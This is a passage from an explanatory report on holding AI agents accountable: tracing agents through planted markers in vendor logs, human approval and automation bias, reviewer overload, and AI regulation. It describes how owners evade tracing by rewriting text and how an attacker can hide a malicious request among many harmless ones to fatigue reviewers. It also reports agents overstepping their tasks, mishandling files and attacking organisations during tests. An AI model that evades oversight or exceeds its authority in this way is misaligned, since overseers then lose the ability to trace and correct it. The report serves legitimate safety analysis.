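Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find an agent's owner without the agent's cooperation. Many capable agents run on models hosted by an AI vendor, so the vendor receives much of what they read and can log it under the customer's account. An investigator can plant distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the vendor can then search its logs for that text to find the account.

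If an agent is sending scam messages, for example, the police or a platform's abuse team could pose as a victim and include an invented reference code in their reply. They would then ask each participating vendor to search for the code in sessions active around the time of the reply. Each vendor searches its own logs, so the investigators do not see other customers' messages. If a vendor finds a match, it can identify the account and suspend it or investigate further.

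When owners were not trying to hide, the vendor's search found every code that reached the model. Some agents strip down or summarise web pages before the model reads them, but the visible codes for which Chocron and colleagues report results still reached the model more than 60% of the time.

An owner who expects such a search can rewrite all incoming text and destroy the code. To counter this, the investigators plant characteristics that survive rewording, such as an angry tone combined with a particular topic. Each characteristic is common, so the match depends on the combination. The investigators secretly draw *k* characteristics from a list of *n*, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain at least *m* of the *k*. The list for conversations had 30 entries, and drawing five gives 142,506 possible combinations, so an owner who knows the whole list still does not know which five to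 remove.

Chocron and colleagues tested this with five characteristics on synthetic conversations, real web pages, and an agent that solved hacking exercises. They tried two kinds of evasion. In the first, the owner rephrased everything without knowing the list. In the second, the owner knew the list and rewrote every listed characteristic that appeared.

| | Matches needed | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
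|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting worked on conversations but not on web pages, because a page repeats its purpose in menus, headings and text, while each characteristic of a conversation appeared in fewer places. Planting nine characteristics instead of five made conversations much harder to disguise, and targeted rewriting then lowered detection only from 100% to 84.7%. The rewriting also removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers, which a scammer might need. An owner could instead discard every conversation that has suspiciously many of the listed characteristics, but in one test this also discarded 84% of unmarked conversations.

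False matches are a bigger problem at the scale of a real vendor. If 10,000 conversations are active during the search window, an error rate of 1.5% produces 150 false matches. A stricter rule, six matches out of nine, cuts this to 20 but finds only 79% of marked conversations. Repeating the original test with new characteristics would work better. It would match the guilty account both times in 93% of cases, along with only two or three innocent accounts if the errors in the two rounds were independent. They probably are not, since some customers' conversations will contain more of the listed characteristics than others. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a list of candidates for review, and it would be unsafe to suspend an account on a single match.

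The reported figures may also overstate how well the method works. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text to analyze. The false-match rate for hacking came from only 150 sessions. In a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, defenders would have to place the content in files that the agent was about to read. The vendor's searchable logs would also have to include its internal evaluations as well as its customers' accounts.

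### Agents and harms that tracing cannot reach

An owner can avoid the procedure by downloading a model and running it on private machines, where no vendor keeps logs. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method. They argue that even malicious owners prefer vendors' models because these are the most capable, and cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets. This argument is good when applied to difficult attacks but weaker for simple scams, which a free model may handle well enough. It will weaken further as free models improve.

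Agent IDs are meant to help repair delegation, but their adoption depends on incentives. Shops and websites could refuse agents without IDs, but they would lose the customers who use those agents. Chan and colleagues add that a site may struggle to tell agents from ordinary software, which has no ID either. Adoption is therefore likely to be uneven. A company that installs rollbacks benefits at once, whereas an agent ID is useful only when others recognise it, so each company has a reason to let others go first. A dominant company may even gain by refusing to recognise its rivals' IDs.

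Progress so far is patchy, even among organisations with good reasons to move early. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry standards body for digital identity, told NIST in March that the systems agents would rely on were "still maturing". In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said the US government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

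Rapid adoption can also be dangerous, because a flawed standard is hard to replace once everyone depends on it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to share routes for internet traffic. The protocol does not verify these routes, and in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally brought it down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version.

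Better tracing also exposes the people behind agents. Flanagan imagines a traveller who asks an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, fits a budget and arrives in time for a job interview the traveller is hiding from their employer. Ordinary web tracking might reveal visits to airline sites, but a detailed record of the delegation could reveal the condition, the budget and the interview. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked IDs could help attackers choose targets. Planting content avoids requiring every owner to disclose an identity in advance, but vendors must still keep sensitive logs of what their customers' agents read.

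Chan and colleagues leave out diffuse harms such as widespread unemployment, which they expect to require broader economic and political responses. If 10,000 firms each replaced a few clerks with AI agents, an investigator with perfect records could identify every firm, agent and task, and might find that no agent had exceeded its authority. If any one of those firms kept its clerks, unemployment would barely change.

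## Keeping humans in the loop

Tracing an agent to its owner helps only after harm has occurred. A human check can prevent harm if the checker has a fair chance of noticing the problem. People use "human in the loop" loosely for three arrangements. In the strict sense, the agent waits for approval before it acts, such as a clerk's permission to pay a supplier. Under supervision, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene, which was the operator's job in Tempe. Under review afterwards, someone examines the finished work, such as a week of payments, and corrects what they still can.

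The arrangements differ most when nobody is paying attention. If the clerk goes to lunch, an agent that needs approval stops, while a supervised agent keeps working unwatched. A review after the fact can wait until the clerk returns, but the money may be gone by then.

Software developers mix these methods. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners described setting limits in advance, following the agent as it worked and checking the results later, depending on trust, time pressure and what could go wrong. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made the results simpler to review, so checking later may become harder if tasks grow.

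### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an agent asks a clerk to approve a payment of $40,000. The clerk needs time to open the order and the delivery record, and information from beyond the agent's summary. The clerk must also be able to tell whether the invoice matches the goods, have the authority to refuse, and face no penalty for refusing. A clerk whose bonus depends on invoices cleared per hour is penalized for refusing, even if the other conditions are met. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sets out similar conditions and adds that the check must come before the consequence.

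Information is probably the hardest of these to supply. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the facts needed to judge an action may lie outside it. If an agent copies a customer list into a folder on Monday and shares the folder with a contractor on Tuesday, each request looks routine, and only someone who remembers Monday's would see the leak. The effect of a single request can also be hard to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks like ordinary installation, but approving it lets the agent run any code in the script.

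### The case for human judgment

Human review can be worth having even if people miss many errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a flexible agent can act in more ways than anyone can list or test beforehand, so somebody has to catch some failures while it runs. A person may also know something the agent doesn't, such as that the supplier went bankrupt last week. And people do refuse some requests for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents.

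Approval also preserves responsibility, because a manager who signs off a payment can explain the decision to an auditor and bear the consequences. Waiting for approval slows the agent down, which is a nuisance for a draft email but useful for payments. An agent can repeat a mistaken payment hundreds of times before anyone looks at the accounts, and a required signature can stop the agent at the first one if the reviewer notices the mistake.

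### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers often miss AI errors because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped, but very experienced readers still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

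*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among pathology experts, who made their own estimates before they saw the AI's. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 and abandoned a right answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. That share includes assessments where the AI was right, so it isn't comparable with the mammography figures. Time pressure did not make the experts abandon right answers more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

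Much of the older evidence for automation bias comes from people who had little stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers with no stake or expertise in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The mammography result shows that experts can still be susceptible, although the radiologists were reading test cases.

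The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. This is mildly encouraging, since it is easier for an employer to change how much work a correction takes than to change human psychology.

Reviewers can work hard and still miss defects, though. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected what their agents had produced, but did not generate the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed much the same from task to task while their success at finding defects varied widely, so an employer would learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

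### How people answer permission requests

In everyday use, people approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic first reported a 93% approval rate in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it.

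Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. They also gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check that blocks risky actions without asking the user. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
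|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6%, so the human approval added almost nothing. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the check missed, or 5%, which suggests that the two tended to miss the same commands. Testers also grew fatigued, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

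Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because auto mode lets its agent work longer without interruption. The testers were also working in an artificial environment with nothing to lose, which tends to exaggerate automation bias. People guarding their own company's database would probably do better, but they would have to do several times better to match the automated check.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

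Many users stop answering permission requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give it more freedom. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 105 of 290 reported failures partly to problems with user review. In 80 of them the user had approved everything automatically, in 31 the request did not explain what the action would do, and some involved both. Because these reports cover only failures, they can't show how often automatic approval causes trouble.

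Letting users write their own standing rules did poorly in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action, a second reviewed only the ten that an AI model had escalated to them, and a third wrote rules in advance. According to a summary by Salerno and colleagues, the rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. The model had escalated all seven, so people made the final mistakes in the second group.

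### How many agents one person can supervise

Some of these failures happen because reviewers have too little time. A reviewer who receives 600 requests in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, without breaks. That is enough to read a short command, but not to open an order, compare it with a delivery record and ring the supplier.

Suppose the 600 requests come from ten agents, so that each makes 7.5 an hour, and that a proper check takes four minutes. Each agent then takes up 30 minutes of a reviewer's time every hour, so a reviewer can handle two agents and the company would need five reviewers. If only one request in ten needs a person, each agent takes up three minutes an hour and each reviewer can handle 20. Real limits are lower, because people need breaks and requests arrive in bunches.

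In management research, the span of control is the number of subordinates one person can handle. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents, asking how many an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error. The span depends on the task and should be narrower where mistakes are more serious.

In live supervision, the time an operator has to step in matters more than the number of requests. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites research showing that oversight gets worse when one operator watches several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure. The time an operator has is one of the best predictors of whether they take over successfully, and it often matters more than their experience.

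Overload can even make a stricter policy less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews and then tires. The chance of catching a dangerous action at review number *n* is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)) for n > C.

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's catch rate for dangerous actions falls to half by the 50th review and to a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. When the reviewer saw all of them, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When an automated filter sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64%, that figure fell to 42%, even though the filter let some dangerous actions pass.

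An attacker could exploit the same weakness by adding harmless requests to hide a malicious one. In the simulation, 50 harmless requests were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval if the system sent most routine actions to the reviewer. Under a more selective policy, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless requests.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. Anthropic's testers got worse as requests accumulated, which supports the curve's general shape, but they missed more than four-fifths of dangerous commands even when fresh. A lighter load would probably help such reviewers less than the simulation implies.

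Long use of automation may also weaken a reviewer's skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the rare moment when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think this applies to AI agents. They also warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward plans that are easy to skim, and later agents may become harder to check. They present this feedback loop as a possibility, and nobody has yet shown it operating at scale.

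*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls reviewer overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in well before any visible failure. Overload also fits the one-actor test for structural risk, since a company that replaces an exhausted reviewer but still sends the new one 600 requests a day will have much the same risk.

### The moral crumple zone

When such a check fails, the reviewer is the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person in this position has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

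In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and sorted them into three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some insist that officials keep the discretion to overrule an algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume an ability to oversee algorithms that, according to the evidence, people lack. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability. In one of his examples, Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false face-recognition match, and the department blamed its investigators' work.

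The Tempe operator had some control over the outcome, but Uber's decisions about staffing and software had made a lapse on her part more likely and more dangerous. A clerk who has 48 seconds to review each payment is less to blame for a mistake. Human approval preserves responsibility only if the reviewer could realistically have refused; otherwise it puts responsibility on the wrong person.

Green would put the burden of proof on government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case democratically. This would catch unworkable oversight before anyone had to take the blame for it, but only if agencies tested their reviewers honestly.

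### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law takes a step in this direction. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, but an ordinary coding assistant would not usually count. The people in charge must be able to:

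- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement for policing and border control where it is disproportionate under the law. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

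The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

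Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers overseers' access to information and their power to stop a system fairly well. It is weaker on the conditions that fail most often in practice, because it sets no minimum time for a decision, no limit on how many systems one person oversees, and no protection for an overseer who refuses. Making overseers "aware" of automation bias is also a modest safeguard. The article's effect may depend largely on whether regulators interpret "effectively" as requiring evidence that overseers catch errors.

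### Repairing the review

The most promising repair is to ask people for approval less often. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that stop an agent or call a person, with closer monitoring where the stakes are high, the action is hard to undo, or the agent has wide powers. Tomašev and colleagues likewise suggest that in uncertain conditions an agent should call for help when it needs it instead of stopping at fixed checkpoints. Anthropic's auto mode works roughly like this and returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode's check missed 11% of the planted commands, so a person who sees only what the monitor flags will miss some of the worst actions. It is safer to require approval for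 irreversible and critical actions whether or not the monitor flags them.

Reviewers also need questions they can answer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* favours showing an action's consequence at the moment of approval. In the earlier example, the reviewer would see that sharing the folder sends the customer list outside the company. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then presenting all the changes together. The 39% rejection rate for plans, compared with 3% for single permissions, fits this advice, although people may reject plans simply because they want something different. Salerno and colleagues add that software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

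Other repairs concern the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation, take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. They also recommend planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them, which would give employers evidence about the quality of review that approval rates can't provide. But these tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to punish reviewers instead of reducing their workload. Nobody who benefits from an approval should grant it.

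None of this helps when an agent acts faster than a person can react. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stop buttons and rollbacks may fail against agents that work at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions. In those cases, people have to set limits beforehand, such as a spending cap.

A company can also limit how many agents each person supervises, and make the agents wait when that person's queue is full. Overload then causes delays instead of careless approvals, and managers are more likely to notice delays. But the delays will also give managers a reason to raise the limit or remove the reviewer.

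## The case for changing incentives: regulation and standards

An employer that limits how many AI agents each reviewer supervises will work more slowly than a competitor that does not. In the earlier example, proper review of ten agents took five people. A competitor that leaves the same queue to one person spends a fifth as much on review and can charge less. Customers may not notice the difference until something goes wrong, so the careful employer has to cut its reviewers or lose business.

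If a company would lose its place in the market by being cautious, better oversight tools will go unused. A rule that binds every competitor removes this disadvantage, because no company can get ahead by skipping oversight. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded from Uber's crash in Tempe that more and better engineers might have helped, but that reducing the risk also required changing the pressures on those engineers. Senator Adam Schiff applies the same reasoning to AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), which supports independent monitors inside the companies and argues that only legislation can make every company accept them.

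Evidence from OpenAI suggests that at least one leading AI developer has felt a conflict between innovation and safety. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and that nobody acted on them. Executives had called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. One company's emails can't show how a whole industry behaves, and some people in the industry deny that the conflict exists. Duball quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying after a White House meeting in September that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If Huang is right, companies will adopt good safety tools without being forced.

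### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

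A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. If *µ* is large, capability mostly decides who wins. If *µ* is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable one by cutting precautions.

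The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose *n* teams all choose the same *s*, and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

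*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Both would prefer a safer race, but neither gains by taking more care if the other does not.

### What makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

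| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other and when winning depends more on skill. Surprisingly, it is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. However, adding teams can make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then unlikely to beat all the others.

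The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, whereas AI companies release one system after another and several can profit at once. In an online discussion of the paper, *ai arms race*, a reader objected that developers may need some safety to make an AI effective at all. This is a good point about everyday reliability, since few people will buy an agent that deletes their files, but it is weaker for rare disasters, which customers can't observe before they buy.

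### Adding a regulator to the race

The same discussion mentions adding a government regulator to the model. The simplest version is a legal minimum for *s*. Suppose that, of the two bitter rivals who each choose 0.5, team A alone raises its safety level to 0.9. A's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, but the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 43%, because B now usually wins.

A legal minimum safety level of 0.9 for both teams leaves each with an even chance of winning and cuts the chance of disaster to 10%. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.45. This may be one reason why, as Schiff notes, the biggest AI companies have been asking for regulation.

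B might not stay at 0.5, though. If B could see that A's precautions were permanent, its best reply would be to raise its own level to about 0.75, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 20%. So one team's caution can help a good deal if the team cannot go back on it. But if A is free to change its mind, it does better by cutting its own level to about 0.65. B would then cut too, and the two would drift back to 0.5 if the legal minimum didn't prevent it.

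### Four ways a rule can change the payoffs

A ban attaches a penalty to the risky choice, and the company weighs the size of that penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. In the earlier table, a developer with a cautious rival gains 2 by being reckless, so a regulator that catches only half of reckless releases needs a penalty of more than 4. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence altogether, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a ban would have to define a technology that developers are still trying to build, and it would give up the benefits of any safe version.

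Under a licensing system, a company may not release its product until a regulator approves it. A company that finishes early by skipping precautions gains little, because its product still has to wait for approval. Licensing also shifts the burden of proof from the regulator, which would have to show that a company broke a ban, to the company, which must show that its product is safe enough. The drawback is that licensing also delays safe products while the regulator examines them.

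Mandatory tests make every competitor pay for the same check, so no company can save money by skipping it. Legislators can require technical controls in the same way. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The Act would make one of the tools for repairing delegation a legal duty. But these requirements change little if a company can still release a system that fails the test or lacks the control.

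Disclosure leaves the choice to the company but lets customers, investors and courts react to it. Customers' distrust can make recklessness unprofitable, but only if they know which company was reckless. They also have less reason to react when the harm falls on strangers. Publishing each company's safety practices would help customers, but the race model suggests that publishing its capabilities could intensify the race, so it might be better for companies to report those to a regulator in confidence. However, leading companies already advertise their models' abilities, so secrecy might achieve little.

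### European enforcement

The European Union's AI Act uses several of these methods. It requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to disclose information about them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. If an investigation finds that a developer has broken them, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of annual sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

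The fine alone may be too small to deter a company that is racing its competitors. Three percent of yearly sales is about 11 days of revenue. If a six-month delay for safety work would cost a company 10% of its yearly sales, it would lose less by releasing at once and paying the fine. Losing access to the European market is a much bigger threat.

The first test of these powers concerns the Hugging Face intrusion and a similar case in which Anthropic's model Claude attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could open in December or January, although the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

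The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so it may not cover them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act extends that far. If the exemption applies, the Act's safeguards would begin only after some of the most dangerous work had finished.

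### State laws and proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law, but some states have acted. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for such reports. Duball reports that most other state legislation is narrower, covering subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions.

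These laws rely mainly on disclosure, and their penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. The maximum European fine would be $600 million for a company with yearly sales of $20 billion.

Congress had three main proposals for the most advanced AI in early December, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

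| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

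All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. Earlier proposals treated state laws differently. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

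The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, so it would cover some of the work that Europe's research exemption may leave out. It would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Its sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The proposal is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

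### The White House Accord

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary safety accord. The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

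By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

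Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

In the payoff table, a developer that breaks such a promise still gets its payoff of 5. The accord may help in a smaller way, because six companies act by the same date, so nobody has to go first. Outsiders can also see whether a company misses a public deadline. An audit's quality will be harder for them to judge, especially if a company can choose an undemanding auditor. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, are not among the six.

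Two weeks before the accord was signed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined a coalition urging the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent (ARI 2026). The coalition wrote that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

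### Standards and the duty to follow them

Laws often state what a company must achieve and leave the method to technical standards. A law might require developers to test whether a model can break into computer networks. A standard would then specify which networks to use, what tools the model gets and how many times it may try. These details can change the result. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, an auditor who allows one attempt will probably see no break-in, while an auditor who allows 20 has an 88% chance of seeing at least one. Without a standard, both could say they had done the test the law requires.

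Standards can also make products compatible, as the proposed formats for agents' credentials would. Once a compatibility standard is popular, companies mostly follow it without being forced to, because their products otherwise won't work with everyone else's. But safety standards need a separate duty to follow them, from a law or a large customer's contract, because a company that quietly runs one attempt instead of the required 20 saves money and loses nothing unless someone finds out.

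The AI Act connects regulation and standards. Regulators presume that a company following an officially recognised European standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that uses another method has to show that the method meets those requirements. This makes compliance easier to check, but it also makes the law depend on standards committees finishing their work on time. Late standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules on human oversight. The White House Accord avoids this delay by letting companies write their own internal standards, so two companies could both keep their promises and still have very different safeguards.

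### Who writes the rules

Companies know more about AI than most regulators do, and they have money to spend on lobbying. They may capture the regulator, so that rules meant for the public end up protecting the industry. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release.

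Capture can also work through rules that are too strict. A large company can easily afford an expensive audit that may ruin a new competitor. In the race model, fewer teams usually means less danger, but the remaining companies would also gain power over prices and the regulator. To avoid this, the original FRONTIER Act made its requirements depend on the developer's size.

The risk of capture is a reason to draft rules in public and to give regulators their own funding and experts. It is a poor argument for leaving the matter to the companies, since they would then write all the rules themselves. Publicity seems to have helped in this case. AI safety advocates widely criticised the leaked draft, and the two strongest proposals in Congress appeared after it. Capture will be harder to prevent once a law has passed, because lobbyists will keep working on it after the public stops paying attention.

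### Rules that arrive too late

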